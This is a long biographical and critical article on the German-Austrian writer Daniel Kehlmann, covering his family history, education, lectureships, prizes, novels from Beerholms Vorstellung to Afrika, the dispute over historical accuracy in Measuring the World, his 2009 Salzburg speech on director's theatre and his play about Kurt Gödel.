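# Daniel Kehlmann: his career as a novelist, playwright and screenwriter, and his turn to artificial intelligence

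## Origins, education, teaching posts and prizes

Daniel Kehlmann is a novelist, playwright and screenwriter who writes in German and holds both German and Austrian citizenship. He became famous with *Measuring the World* (*Die Vermessung der Welt*, 2005), a comic novel about the explorer Alexander von Humboldt and the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss that has appeared in more than forty languages. Two later novels, *Tyll* (2017) and *The Director* (*Lichtspiel*, 2023), reached the shortlist of the International Booker Prize, an annual British prize for fiction translated into English. In 2021 he gave a lecture about trying to write a story with a computer program.

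### Family and schooling

Kehlmann was born in Munich on 13 January 1975 to Dagmar Mettler, a German actress, and Michael Kehlmann, an Austrian theatre and television director. Michael owed much of his reputation to *Radetzkymarsch* (1965), a television film of Joseph Roth's novel about the decline of the Habsburg empire. His Roth films *Job*, *Tarabas* and *Flight without End* followed between 1978 and 1985, while his son was growing up, although Birgit Lermen's *Einführung in das Werk von Daniel Kehlmann*, an introduction written for the Konrad Adenauer Foundation in about 2009, dates several of the Roth films to the 1960s. The International Literature Festival Berlin lists Daniel's grandfather, Eduard Kehlmann, as an author, and the entry *Daniel Kehlmann* on The Modern Novel, a website about world fiction, describes him as an expressionist.

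In 1981 the family moved to Vienna, Michael's home city, where Kehlmann attended the Kollegium Kalksburg, a Jesuit school. He then studied philosophy and German literature at the University of Vienna, according to an older biography on BookBrowse, an American book site. The Berlin festival mistakenly says he studied philosophy and literature at the "Kollegium Karlsburg". Alex's *Kehlmann, Daniel*, an entry in a Swedish lexicon of authors, says he was at the university from 1993 to 1999. Lermen adds that he worked at the Austrian Academy of Sciences.

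He completed his degree with a diploma thesis on Friedrich Schiller's theory of alienation, then started but never finished a doctorate on the sublime in Immanuel Kant. Kant used the term for the feeling we get when something, such as a storm or a mountain range, is too vast or powerful for our imagination, but we notice that our reason is a match for it. According to Alex, Kehlmann dropped the doctorate when he became a full-time author. The Modern Novel attributes this to his success as a writer, although the books he published in 1999 and 2001 sold badly. Neither source gives a year.

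He kept his interest in Kant. *Der bestirnte Himmel über mir* ("The Starry Sky above Me") is a book-length conversation about Kant between Kehlmann and the philosopher Omri Boehm, and one chapter returns to the sublime. Kehlmann recalls that as a student he got through the *Critique of Pure Reason* only because the poet Heinrich Heine had described it as a book that frightens the spirits of the night. He thinks Kant's notorious pedantry came from the need to avoid falling ill. Kant was nearly fifty, had an enormous work still to write and lived at a time when doctors could do nothing for him, so he lived by the clock. According to Kehlmann, this routine removed the disorder that fiction needs, which is why he let Kant into *Measuring the World* only as a senile old man. Many reviewers took the scene for mockery, but Kehlmann says he meant the opposite.

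His father's family history bears more directly on his later subjects. Michael Kehlmann, born in Vienna in 1927, came from assimilated Jews who had converted to Christianity as adults. In a 2025 interview with The Forward, *In America, a German-Austrian novelist hears echoes of his father’s life*, Kehlmann said his grandfather forged papers and bribed witnesses until the files listed him and his wife as half Jews. This kept Michael in school for a while, but the school later expelled him because of his background. He then had to work in a factory that supplied the war effort, where he was so bad at the job that his colleagues took him for a Soviet saboteur. Towards the end of the war, the authorities arrested him at a party with members of the resistance, though he did not belong to it. He did about three months of forced labour in a camp at Maria Lanzendorf, near Vienna, and got out when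 a fellow prisoner bribed an official, who released a whole group. Many relatives did not survive, and Kehlmann says he grew up with "the constant notion of family as something absent".

The Forward calls the place a concentration camp. A few years earlier, in *Daniel Kehlmann introduced and interviewed by Rosie Goldsmith*, Kehlmann called it a labour camp and gave his father's age as seventeen, which fits the last winter of the war. The two versions agree on the main facts, but both rest on what Kehlmann's father told him, and neither interviewer cites a document. Goldsmith, a journalist who had known Kehlmann for years without knowing of his Jewish background, asked what had changed. He said he had felt a growing need to talk about it and had done so in speeches in Austria against the FPÖ, the right-wing populist party then in government. The classroom scenes of *The Director* draw on his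 father's schooldays.

### The books before 2005

Kehlmann started writing at fifteen, with bad poems that by his own account nobody has ever seen. At about that time, in 1990, his father filmed *The Master of the Day of Judgment* by Leo Perutz, a Viennese novelist of the early twentieth century who wrote intricate plots on the border of history and the fantastic. The film may have introduced Kehlmann to Perutz's work. He told Goldsmith that Perutz was a huge influence on him, that he most admired how well the books were constructed, and that he could not imagine writing a novel without a plot.

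Kehlmann finished his first book, *Beerholms Vorstellung* (1997), as a student, and it came out when he was twenty-two. *Vorstellung* means both a stage performance and something imagined. The narrator, Arthur Beerholm, is a conjuror who can no longer tell deception from truth, and at the height of his powers he gives up magic for fear that the most improbable thing might come true. Lermen reports that Austrian and German critics liked the book, but the large newspapers did not cover it in their arts pages. A volume of stories, *Unter der Sonne* ("Under the Sun"), followed in 1998. Its characters are ordinary people whose lives change suddenly through an accident or a decision of their own.

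Kehlmann published *Mahlers Zeit* ("Mahler's Time", 1999) with Suhrkamp, one of Germany's leading literary publishers. Its hero is a gifted physicist who believes he has worked out why time runs in one direction, and the reader cannot tell whether he has had an insight or a breakdown. The *Neue Zürcher Zeitung*, a Zurich daily, praised it as the work of a fully formed writer. In the novella *Der fernste Ort* ("The Farthest Place", 2001), a young insurance clerk called Julian pretends to have died in a swimming accident so that he can start again as someone else. Neither book sold well, and by twenty-six Kehlmann had four books but not many readers. He also wrote reviews and essays for newspapers and magazines, including *Der Spiegel* and the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*.

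*Me and Kaminski* (*Ich und Kaminski*, 2003) changed Kehlmann's standing. Sebastian Zöllner, a young and unscrupulous art critic, attaches himself to the aged painter Kaminski to extract his life's secrets for a biography. Zöllner narrates the novel and is so self-absorbed that readers have to work out for themselves what is actually going on. Kehlmann has described him as a highly unpleasant narrator with whom the reader has no chance to identify. The novel's target is the art business and the press that depends on it.

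Lermen calls *Me and Kaminski* (2003) Kehlmann's breakthrough, as does Esther Delp in *Kommt, Geister*, a notice published by Goethe University Frankfurt in 2014. Both count its success abroad as part of the breakthrough. That seems a little generous, since the English translation appeared only in 2008, two years after that of *Measuring the World*, and Kehlmann told Goldsmith that no theatre would have considered a play of his before *Measuring the World*. The 2003 novel established him with critics and some foreign publishers, but the large readership came two years later.

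### Lectureships and fellowships

German universities regularly invite working writers to lecture on poetics, which here means how literature comes about and has little to do with verse. (The Berlin festival describes Kehlmann as lecturing "on poetry", which is a mistranslation.) The writer speaks about reading and writing on a few evenings, to students and the public, and a publisher usually prints the text. The invitation is an honour and does not make the writer a professor.

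Kehlmann has held several of these posts. BookBrowse lists Mainz, Wiesbaden and Göttingen without dates. The most recent prize in its biography is from 2007, so the Mainz and Wiesbaden posts cannot be much later than that. Lermen dates the Göttingen lectures to November 2006. Kehlmann staged them as a conversation with himself, largely about how he had written *Measuring the World*, and published them in 2007 as *Diese sehr ernsten Scherze* ("These Very Serious Jokes"). In 2010 the University of Cologne made him the first holder of a lectureship at Morphomata, its international research college. The resulting book (Wilhelm Fink, 2012) traces the post's name to Goethe's word *Literatoren*, for writers and intellectuals who mediate between cultures.

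The best known of the series is the one in Frankfurt, where Kehlmann gave five lectures between 3 June and 1 July 2014. The first edition of the book, *Kommt, Geister* ("Come, Spirits"), appeared in March 2015 (Kehlmann 2015). According to Delp's notice, the lectures were held in the university's main lecture hall at six in the evening, with free entry, and were followed by a reading at the city's Literaturhaus on 2 July.

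Kehlmann opened with Peter Alexander, the singer and film comedian whom he calls the most popular entertainer in Germany from the fifties into the eighties. He describes showing one of Alexander's films to some Americans who had been making fun of Günter Grass and his moralising. After nine minutes they threatened him with violence, so he switched it off, and nobody felt like laughing at Grass any more. He argues that German films of the Nazi years kept quiet about a great deal but were often competently made, whereas in the comedies of the 1950s the silence itself became the content. He thinks this is why the comedies drive a viewer to despair in a way that ordinary bad films do not. He contrasts them with a story by the poet Ingeborg Bachmann, who gave the first Frankfurt lectures in 1959. In it, former soldiers and their former victims drink at the same Viennese table more than ten years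 after the war. He admires the story because it goes beyond indignation and asks why the victims sit there. Kehlmann was thus already thinking about film, complicity and what people agree not to mention nine years before *The Director*.

In 2015 Kehlmann took up the Eberhard Berent Goethe Chair in the Department of German at New York University. Thought Gallery's *You Should Have Left*, a notice for a public conversation with him, gives the chair's full title. It is unclear whether he still holds it, because Simon Speakers' *Daniel Kehlmann Award-Winning Writer, Screenwriter, Novelist*, an agency profile from 2026, states only that he "has held" the chair. *Daniel Kehlmann*, from his American publisher, Penguin Random House, dates his fellowship at the New York Public Library's Cullman Center to 2016–17. Fellows there get a stipend, an office and an academic year with the library's collections.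 The fellowship coincided with the later part of his work on *Tyll*, since he told The Independent that he was about two-thirds of the way through the book when Donald Trump won the 2016 election.

He still accepts one-off invitations to lecture. The University of Wisconsin announced him as a guest lecturer in Mosse Lectures' *The Long Night Comes to an End* (2026). He is also a member of the Academy of Sciences and Literature in Mainz and the German Academy for Language and Literature, according to Berliner Festspiele's *Daniel Kehlmann*.

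These moves explain most of the disagreement among sources about where he lives. In about 2009 Lermen wrote that he lived in Vienna and Berlin-Kreuzberg, and Berliner Festspiele still listed those two cities after *F* appeared in 2013. He was living in Manhattan by the time *Tyll* came out in English in 2020, and was back in Berlin when Goldsmith met him. In 2026, The Booker Prizes' *Reading guide* listed Vienna, Berlin and New York, while *Daniel Kehlmann für den International Booker Prize 2026 nominiert*, from his German publisher Rowohlt, listed Berlin and New York. Rowohlt's list is more accurate, because when Kehlmann spoke to The Forward from his home in Harlem in 2025, he was dividing his time between there and Berlin. He added that his family are not American citizens and might have to leave at short notice.

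### Prizes

The table leaves out awards for single books and plays.

| Year | Prize | Awarding body |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Förderpreis (a grant for younger writers) | Austrian Federal Chancellery |
| 2005 | Candide Prize | Literary Society of Minden |
| 2006 | Literature Prize of the Konrad Adenauer Foundation | Konrad Adenauer Foundation |
| 2006 | Kleist Prize | Heinrich von Kleist Society |
| 2007 | Welt Literature Prize | *Die Welt*, a daily newspaper |
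| 2008 | Thomas Mann Prize | City of Lübeck |
| 2018 | Friedrich Hölderlin Prize | City of Bad Homburg |
| 2018 | Frank Schirrmacher Prize | Frank Schirrmacher Foundation |
| 2019 | Anton Wildgans Prize | Federation of Austrian Industries |
| 2021 | Elisabeth Langgässer Prize | Town of Alzey |
| 2024 | Ludwig Börne Prize | Ludwig Börne Foundation, Frankfurt |
| 2025 | Library Lion | New York Public Library |

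Thought Gallery lists two more early prizes, the Heimito von Doderer Prize (2006) and the Swedish Per Olov Enquist Prize (2008). The awards tend to follow his bestsellers, although they nominally honour a body of work. Three came in 2006, the year after *Measuring the World*. After 2010 he won little besides the Nestroy theatre prize until 2018, the year after *Tyll*.

The Konrad Adenauer Foundation, which is close to Germany's Christian Democrats, presented its prize to Kehlmann in Weimar and chose the mathematician Roland Bulirsch to give the speech of praise. Bulirsch called Kehlmann a worthy descendant of the great Viennese men of letters. He praised his exact descriptions of seemingly unimportant things and compared his stories to Maupassant's, which begin harmlessly and often end in an abyss.

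In his speech for the Anton Wildgans Prize, which goes to Austrian writers, Kehlmann asked whether he was an Austrian author at all, according to the bookseller Bookbot's description of his collected speeches. In 2006 he had avoided choosing between German and Austrian by calling himself a German-language writer. He told Goldsmith that the simplest answer is that he is both, because he has both passports. He added that his formative years were all in Austria, and that the more time he spends among northern Germans, the fonder he grows of the dark sense of humour he got from Vienna.

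## The novels from Measuring the World to Afrika

### Measuring the World

Kehlmann opens *Die Vermessung der Welt* in September 1828 with Carl Friedrich Gauss, the greatest mathematician in the country, hiding in bed. Gauss has promised in a weak moment to attend a congress of naturalists in Berlin, and Alexander von Humboldt, who invited him, will not release him from the promise. Gauss insults his wife, smashes a jug and calms down only when his elderly mother pinches his cheek and asks where her brave boy is. Once the two men have met, Kehlmann goes back to their childhoods and tells their lives in turn. Humboldt spends the years from 1799 to 1804 in Spanish America, measuring every hill and crawling into every hole he finds, while Gauss hardly leaves home and works out that space is curved.

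Kehlmann told the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* that *Measuring the World* grew out of the contrast between Humboldt, who went everywhere and always took Germany with him, and Gauss, who went nowhere and had a free mind. The Humboldt scholar Frank Holl collected many such statements in *Die zweitgrößte Beleidigung des Menschen sei die Sklaverei* (2012). Kehlmann calls the novel a rather aggressive satire on being German, and his Humboldt a cross between Don Quixote and Hindenburg, the Prussian field marshal. He also liked the idea of sending a man of Goethe's Weimar into the world of Gabriel García Márquez, where the marvellous is part of daily life.

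Much of the comedy in *Measuring the World* comes from grammar. German has a verb form for reported speech, and Kehlmann uses it for most of the dialogue, without quotation marks. On the road Gauss borrows a manual of gymnastics from his son Eugen, remarks that the author must be out of his mind and throws the book out of the window. That had been his, cries Eugen. So it had seemed to him, says Gauss, and falls asleep. The exchange reads like the minutes of a meeting, which makes the tantrum funnier. The verb form also lets the narrator report what people are supposed to have said without vouching for any of it. Kehlmann wanted to write like a historian who had gone mad. English has no such verb form, so Carol Brown Janeway's translation (2006) has to create the effect through tone alone. In *A Tale of Two Germans*, the novelist Andrew Crumey (2007) noticed a related joke, that Wilhelm von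 Humboldt, who was as illustrious as Alexander, appears simply as "the elder brother".

Gauss and Humboldt are both wrong about themselves. Gauss tells his son Eugen that he could calculate before he could talk, and that as a baby he cried until his father corrected a mistake in counting out the wages. Eugen knows that his brother Joseph made this up and that Gauss has heard it so often that he now believes it. In Berlin, Humboldt orders Gauss to stand still for fifteen minutes while Louis Daguerre tries out an early camera. Gauss tears himself away, and the plate shows only a blur with a hand and three shoes in it. Humboldt throws the plate out of the window and forgets it, as he forgets all his failures.

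The novel came out in September 2005 and reached the shortlist of the first German Book Prize. The timing was lucky, because a year earlier the poet Hans Magnus Enzensberger had relaunched Humboldt's *Kosmos* with a first printing of 50,000 and a publicity campaign that made Humboldt a national hero. Kehlmann was writing his last chapters at the time. He later said that an admiring article in *Der Spiegel* had disrupted his work, because its portrait of Humboldt was so unlike his own, and that he would probably have given up if he had just started.

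### The quarrel over accuracy

Specialists on both men objected. Frans Oort, an emeritus professor of pure mathematics at Utrecht, defended Gauss in a review also headed *Measuring the World* (2008), in which he checked the plot against the dates. In the novel, the young Gauss goes up in a balloon with Pilâtre de Rozier some time after 1791, but Pilâtre had died in 1785. In 1809, eight years after the publication of the book that made Gauss famous, Wilhelm von Humboldt meets him without knowing that he is a mathematician. Eugen leaves for America straight after the Berlin congress, but he actually left in 1830, after a quarrel about gambling debts and the bill for a student party. Gauss found him in Bremen in time to give him travel money and a trunk.

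Kehlmann's portrait of Gauss bothered Oort more than the dates. When Gauss's first wife dies in the novel, he pushes back his chair and tries to get used to the thought of marrying again. The real Gauss wrote to a friend that he had closed the "angelic eyes" in which he had found heaven for five years, and his notes from the next two weeks are tear-stained. Oort does quote Humboldt's remark that Gauss was as cold as a glacier towards strangers, so Kehlmann did not invent the gruffness, but he left out most of the tenderness that went with it. Oort also misses a joke when he asks Kehlmann to document the photograph of 1828, because in the novel that photograph fails and ends up in the yard.

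Holl's objections about Humboldt are more serious, because they concern his conduct. On the Orinoco, Kehlmann's Humboldt wakes to the screams of a chained Indian whom two priests are whipping. He hesitates, says quietly that they have to move on, and does nothing. In his own account of the journey, Humboldt writes that he stepped in and freed the man, and he spends several pages attacking the monks' rule. Kehlmann also gives him an attraction to boys, for which Holl finds no evidence, although few scholars now doubt that Humboldt was homosexual. Other changes are smaller. The novel's Humboldt is tiny, but the real Humboldt's French passport gives his height as 1.73 metres, a good size for the time. The fictional Humboldt wears his uniform to bed, whereas the real one found it a nuisance in the heat and kept it for official visits.

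Holl concedes that Kehlmann was right about the skeletons. Humboldt did take them from a burial cave while his Indian guides looked on in anger, and his diary shows that he felt guilty about it. Holl is less fair when he treats the statistics that Kehlmann's Humboldt compiles on lice in women's hair as one of the traits of a cold, mechanical researcher. The real Humboldt wrote in a letter from Cumaná, in what is now Venezuela, that elegant ladies there began delousing one another as soon as he took out his microscope, and he described how many kinds of louse he found. Holl cites this letter in his article, but on another matter.

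In his Göttingen lectures, Kehlmann defended himself by pointing to the word "novel" on the cover. He argued that this word establishes a pact under which readers accept everything and believe nothing, and that nobody should read the book to find out how things were. Elsewhere he went further, saying that he had manipulated correctness here and there "in the service of truth", and that a writer must know the facts in detail and fill the gaps between them with unscrupulous invention.

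The first defence answers the objection about the balloon. The second does not cover the whipping, because Humboldt had written down what he did, leaving no gap to fill. Neither applies to what Kehlmann published outside the novel. In a newspaper article of October 2004, he wrote that Humboldt believed slavery was the second greatest degradation of man, and the idea that man descended from apes the greatest. Holl treats the line as Kehlmann's invention, and objects that he also used invented material about Humboldt in a foreword to an edition of Darwin, where no reader could suspect fiction.

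### Counting the copies

The reported sales figures for *Measuring the World* are large but not entirely consistent. The Nation's *Humboldt's Gift*, written soon after the American edition appeared, puts hardcover sales at almost a million copies. The literary scholar Stuart Taberner (2011) reports more than a million copies sold by 2007 and over a year at the top of the German bestseller lists. The Dutch novelist Arnon Grunberg wrote in Words Without Borders that the book had sold more than 1.4 million copies in Germany alone. In 2012 Holl put worldwide sales at over two million, but that year the tabloid *Bild* reported 2.3 million for Germany alone. Holl took his number from the film's tie-in book, published by Rowohlt, so it is the publisher's own count and may have been out of date.

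The translation figures are easier to accept. The Nation counted about twenty languages, Taberner forty, and Penguin Random House now gives more than forty. Foreign rights usually accumulate this way. The number again comes from publishers, but they sign the translation contracts and should know how many there are.

Sebastian Shakespeare's *Teutonic Titans*, a review for a British magazine, repeated the claim that *Measuring the World* was the most successful German novel since Patrick Süskind's *Perfume* (1985). Holl makes the stronger claim that it overtook *Perfume*, but cites a literary scholar without giving Süskind's sales, so only the weaker claim is safe.

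The claim that *Measuring the World* was the world's second best-selling novel of 2006 comes from a data column by Jascha Hoffman in *The New York Times*. It is unclear whether the ranking was based on copies sold or on places in national bestseller lists. The English translation appeared only in November 2006, and German hardcover sales since autumn 2005 came to about a million, which seems low for second place worldwide by copies sold. But the novel led the German list for more than a year, so it would do very well in a ranking that combined the lists of several countries.

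### Fame, F and You Should Have Left

Kehlmann followed his bestseller with *Fame* (*Ruhm*, 2009; English translation by Janeway, 2010), a short book of nine loosely linked stories about celebrity, mobile phones and the internet. In the first, a technician buys a phone and starts getting calls meant for a film star. In another, a dying woman on her way to a Swiss clinic pleads with the author to change the plot and let her live. In the *San Francisco Chronicle*, Gregory Leon Miller praised *Fame* as a masterpiece of black humour. Edmund Gordon of *The Observer* admired its wit but found it rather irritating to watch a hugely successful young author shake his head over his own success. He also thought it was a story collection labelled "a novel" on the cover because collections do not sell. The book made the longlist of the Independent Foreign Fiction Prize, a forerunner of the International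 Booker Prize.

*F* (2013; English translation by Janeway, 2014) is about three brothers who live by pretending. Martin is a priest who cannot believe in God, Eric manages money he has already lost, and Iwan paints the pictures that made another artist famous. Their father, a failed writer, leaves them after a hypnotist tells him to make something of his life. Kehlmann had written about deception since his first novel, which features a conjuror, but the frauds in *F* know what they are doing and suffer from it.

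*You Should Have Left* (*Du hättest gehen sollen*, 2016) is a horror story of about a hundred pages, written as a screenwriter's notebook. He rents a house in the mountains with his wife and small daughter to work on a sequel to his one hit. His notes for the script give way to reports about the house, where the angles of a room no longer add up. He also finds warnings in the notebook that he does not remember writing. Janeway died in 2015, and Ross Benjamin translated this book and the novels that followed.

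### Tyll

Till Eulenspiegel is a prankster of German folklore whom legend places in the fourteenth century. A cheap popular book collected his tricks in the early sixteenth century. In *Tyll* (2017), Kehlmann moves him some three hundred years forward into the Thirty Years War, which devastated the German lands between 1618 and 1648. Choosing Tyll gives Kehlmann a familiar hero about whom hardly anything is known. As a travelling jester, Tyll can also plausibly turn up in a village, at a court or on a battlefield.

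The novel's eight chapters are not in chronological order. The first shows Tyll at the height of his fame, in a town that the war has not yet reached. From a tightrope he gets the townspeople to throw their shoes in the air, then watches them fight over whose is whose. The trick comes from the chapbook. Kehlmann has the townspeople tell the story as "we", and by the end of the chapter the war has killed them. The book then goes back to Tyll's childhood. His father Claus is a miller who reads books and broods on the mysteries of the world. Two travelling Jesuits have Claus hanged as a witch, and Tyll flees with Nele, the baker's daughter. He learns his trade from a brutal showman, whom Nele eventually poisons.

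Both Jesuits are historical. Oswald Tesimond had been involved in the Gunpowder Plot against James I of England, and Athanasius Kircher was one of the most celebrated scholars of his century. Kehlmann's Kircher later sets out to find the last dragon, whose blood he expects to cure the plague. He is a darker version of Humboldt, enormously learned and unshakably sure of what he knows, and people die because of it. James's daughter, Elizabeth Stuart, is also a real figure. She and her husband ruled Bohemia for a single winter, and she spends decades in exile insisting on the rank they lost. For a time Tyll is their jester, free to tell them what no courtier would.

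Kehlmann uses an invented count, Martin von Wolkenstein, to joke about historical writing. Wolkenstein survives one of the last battles of the war but cannot describe it in his memoirs, so he copies a passage from Grimmelshausen's *Simplicissimus* (1668), the great German novel of that war. The narrator adds that Grimmelshausen had also seen a battle and been unable to describe it, and had stolen the passage from the translation of an English romance whose author had never been in one. This reads like a reply to twelve years of complaints about Kehlmann's Humboldt, because it suggests that an eyewitness is no more reliable a source than a novelist.

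Critics agreed more about *Tyll* than they had about *Fame*. Roman Bucheli of the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* called it a masterpiece, and Christoph Bartmann of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* thought it Kehlmann's best book since *Measuring the World*. Jon Michaud wrote in *The Washington Post* that each chapter works as a separate story or novella, but that some succeed better than others. In 2019 the novel won the town of Aalen's Schubart Prize. That October, the media site DWDL reported plans for a television series and said the book had sold more than 600,000 copies in German. Four months later *The New York Times* reported sales of almost 600,000 in Germany; the DWDL figure may include Austria and Switzerland. Benjamin's translation came out in February 2020 and was shortlisted for that year's International Booker Prize, which went to the Dutch writer Marieke Lucas Rijneveld.

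### The Director

In *The Director* (*Lichtspiel*, 2023), Kehlmann turned to his father's lifetime and profession, directing. The protagonist, Georg Wilhelm Pabst (1885–1967), was one of the leading film-makers of the Weimar Republic and had a reputation as a man of the left. The novel has three parts, "Outside", "Inside" and "After". In the first, Pabst is in America, where he speaks poor English and makes *A Modern Hero*, a flop. He returns to Europe, and in 1939 he is visiting his ailing mother in Austria, by then part of the Reich, when war breaks out and the borders close.

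Kehlmann takes care that no single step looks like a decision. The caretaker of the family's country house turns out to be the local party boss and bullies them. Pabst is then summoned to Berlin, where the propaganda minister, whom the narrator never names, points out that he could send Pabst to a concentration camp, but could also give him any budget and any actor he likes. Pabst takes the money and tells himself that the regime will pass and the films will last. This is the most serious case of self-deception in Kehlmann's work because the argument is plausible. The real Pabst made *The Comedians* (1941) and *Paracelsus* (1943) under the Nazis, and people still watch them.

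The framework is historical, but Kehlmann invented much of the rest, including Pabst's son Jakob, who becomes a keen member of the Hitler Youth, and the assistant Franz Wilzek, who as a confused old man denies on television that the film *Der Fall Molander* was ever shot. Pabst did shoot it, in Prague in the last months of the war, but it is lost, which left the kind of gap Kehlmann had once said a novelist should fill. In his version, Pabst needs an audience for a concert scene and uses prisoners from a camp as extras. There is no known evidence that Pabst did this, but Leni Riefenstahl used interned Roma and Sinti as extras for *Tiefland*, a production that also appears in the novel. Kehlmann has thus moved a documented crime from Riefenstahl to Pabst. This is a more serious charge than any he made against Humboldt, but it has caused less of an outcry, perhaps because Pabst has no learned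 societies to defend him.

In Germany, Adam Soboczynski of *Die Zeit* praised the novel as a great work about moral failure. Carsten Otte of the *taz*, a left-wing Berlin daily, liked individual scenes but missed psychological depth and did not think the scenes added up to a convincing novel. Critics received Benjamin's translation (2025) even more warmly than *Tyll*. Nina Allan wrote in *The Guardian* that it was Kehlmann's best work yet, and *The New York Times* named it one of the ten best books of the year. On 31 March 2026 it was shortlisted for the International Booker Prize, the second time for both Kehlmann and Benjamin.

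### Afrika

Rowohlt published *Afrika* on 6 November 2026. The novel is about the Berlin conference of 1884 and 1885, at which Bismarck, the German chancellor, assembled the European powers to settle their claims in Africa. No Africans took part. The main character, Strinetzky, is an Austrian diplomat who has embezzled money, is having an expensive love affair and has to fight a duel with a Prussian officer he has insulted. In his panic he discovers an unexpected gift for diplomacy, which affects world politics. His ambassador is busy practising a Liszt piano piece for a birthday party and sees no harm in drawing borders "between elephants and tigers". Strinetzky points out that there are no tigers in Central Africa. Leopold II of Belgium, whose rule over the Congo would be among the most murderous in colonial history, is annoyed because nobody has ironed his newspaper properly.

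Early reviews of *Afrika* were mostly favourable. Julian Meier's review for the Stuttgarter Nachrichten, *Daniel Kehlmanns neuer Roman „Afrika“ erzählt von selbstgefälligen Europäern*, ran on publication day and praised it as a magnificent historical novel. In *Diesseits von Afrika*, for the *taz*, Dirk Knipphals (2026) enjoyed how Kehlmann turns Berlin into the heart of darkness. The homeless warm themselves at fires, men shoot each other dead in the Grunewald forest, and even the waiters look like soldiers, while diplomats in the city discuss how to civilise Africans. Knipphals laughed at the contrast and, though he found it a little obvious, thought it worked within the novel.

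Axel Timo Purr, in *The banality of the powerful*, also laughed, but less as the book went on. In his view, every character's entrance confirms that diplomats are narrow-minded and rulers vain, and the characters have too little inner contradiction. He argues that real holders of power, from Donald Trump to Silicon Valley entrepreneurs, also have charisma and can make people feel that they belong. Kehlmann's, in his view, are too ridiculous for anyone to understand why people follow them, and readers get to feel superior without learning how power works. Purr draws on the critic Moritz Baßler, whose prime example of "Midcult" is *Measuring the World*. Baßler uses the word for fiction that is easy to read but borrows the prestige of high art from its subject and allusions.

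Critics had complained about Kehlmann's characters before. Oort wrote in 2008 that he had made two fascinating men "rather flat", and Otte made much the same criticism of *The Director*. Kehlmann has been open about his method, explaining in 2005 that his Humboldt called for exaggeration, compression and sharpening. This suits a man who does not know himself and is seen from outside, through reported speech. If Purr is right, it works less well in *Afrika*, because there the reader also needs to see why others obey.

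## Plays and screenwriting

### The Salzburg speech

Kehlmann came to the theatre late. His first contribution was a speech criticising *Regietheater*, or "director's theatre", in which directors cut, rearrange or rewrite a play to bring out their own interpretation. He gave the speech on 25 July 2009 to open the Salzburg Festival, Austria's most prestigious summer festival of opera and drama, and later published it as *Die Lichtprobe* ("The Lighting Rehearsal") in his essay collection *Lob* (2010).

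Kehlmann began with his father, Michael, who had believed that a director is the servant of the author and could no longer work in the theatre when this view went out of fashion. In a passage quoted by the South Tyrolean news site stol.it, Kehlmann described how his father's memory then gradually failed, until dementia freed him from knowing that he was disappointed. He then described foreigners who come out of German theatres confused and ask why everything looks so alike, with video walls and people eating spaghetti, why somebody is always smeared with something, and whether the state requires it.

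His main claim, more modest than these jokes, was that staging a play in historical costume is an aesthetic decision, neither better nor worse than modernising it, and certainly not reactionary in itself. He thought this was so hard to say for political reasons. Since nobody reads Marx any more and people only really argue about sport, he said, director's theatre has become the last shrunken remnant of left-wing ideology, and many deeply conservative people consider it beyond criticism. He seems to have meant that the ideology has become a social habit with little politics left in it, since otherwise it would not make sense for conservatives to treat it this way.

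Thomas Oberender, the festival's head of drama, disagreed completely with Kehlmann but thought the debate had done the festival good. According to stol.it, when the two men looked back on the summer together, Oberender said Kehlmann had jumped into a minefield. He found the unease about some trends in the theatre understandable but thought it clumsy to blame it all on the word *Regietheater*. Kehlmann conceded that his tone had been a little ill-mannered. He explained that he had wanted to say something controversial because the greatest danger with such a speech is that it merely invites people to enjoy art.

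In *Die Macht der OhnMächtigen*, a lecture at the same festival on 12 August, the literary scholar Ortrud Gutjahr (2009) made a fuller case for director's theatre. She pointed out that the practice is old. When Goethe staged *Romeo and Juliet* in Weimar in 1812, he cut a third of the text, rewrote important passages and replaced the ending. Max Reinhardt, one of the festival's founders, thought the director had to translate playwrights' "dead plays" into the living language of the stage. This is awkward for Kehlmann, who had opened his speech by quoting Reinhardt. Gutjahr's main argument is that a text acquires meaning only when somebody interprets it. A production in period costume is therefore an interpretation too, and nobody can judge a staging just by comparing it with the text.

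That is a good argument against Michael Kehlmann's principle, because a director who serves the playwright has to know what the playwright wants. But it doesn't refute his son's main claim, because if every staging is an interpretation, a historical staging is as legitimate as any other.

Kehlmann also had allies. A year later the journalist Bernd Berke (2010), in *Theater fressen Texte auf* ("Theatre Devours Texts"), wrote that he had once gone to the theatre for a living and now hardly went at all. He listed the novelist Sibylle Lewitscharoff and the director Luc Bondy among those with similar complaints, although he granted that director's theatre had found hidden riches in old plays. Like Kehlmann, Berke was generalising from productions he had seen. One counterexample was Katie Mitchell's 2009 production of an opera by Luigi Nono, which used live video and which, according to the Salzburg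 Festival, audiences and the press acclaimed.

Kehlmann also put together his own programme for the festival. He invited the magician Juan Tamariz, reflecting the interests of his first novel, and performed as an amateur actor in a staged reading of a work by the British playwright Tom Stoppard.

### Four plays

Kehlmann had said in the Salzburg speech that his father's experience taught him to keep away from the theatre, but two years later his first play was staged. Anna Badora directed the first production of *Geister in Princeton* ("Ghosts in Princeton"), which opened at the Schauspielhaus Graz on 24 September 2011. The German premiere followed at the Renaissance-Theater in Berlin on 8 January 2012, according to the theatre publisher Thomas Sessler Verlag's page on the play. Lists of Kehlmann's works often date this play to 2013 and his second to 2014, at least a year after their premieres.

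The hero is Kurt Gödel (1906–1978), the most important logician of the twentieth century. In 1931 he showed that no consistent system of axioms that a machine could in principle list can prove every truth about whole numbers. In 1949 he found a solution to Einstein's equations for a universe in which a traveller could return to his own past. He believed in ghosts and feared being poisoned, and he died in Princeton because he had stopped eating.

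The play opens with Gödel's funeral, which he attends as a ghost. An Austrian embassy counsellor called Strinetzky awards him a state prize, second class, and the mourners hear the Kaddish, the Jewish prayer for the dead, because people wrongly take Gödel for a Jew. (Kehlmann reused the surname fifteen years later for the Austrian diplomat in *Afrika*.) Gödel then travels back through his life. The cast list in *Vier Stücke* (2019), Kehlmann's collected plays, includes Gödel, Gödel as a child and Gödel's alter ego. IPR, an agency that offers the English version, *Ghosts of Princeton*, quotes Gödel's explanation in its synopsis. He says that time is like a train ride, that the stations still exist when the train is somewhere else, and that the train goes round in a circle.

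The time loops put Gödel inside the kind of universe he had calculated. In the fourth act, Einstein tries to explain to him how logic differs from the real world. Kehlmann chose that act for a reading from the English translation in July 2021, which the Einstein Forum announced in *Einsteinian Interlude* (2021). The conversation matters because Gödel's fears were not illogical, since it makes sense to refuse food if somebody really is poisoning it.

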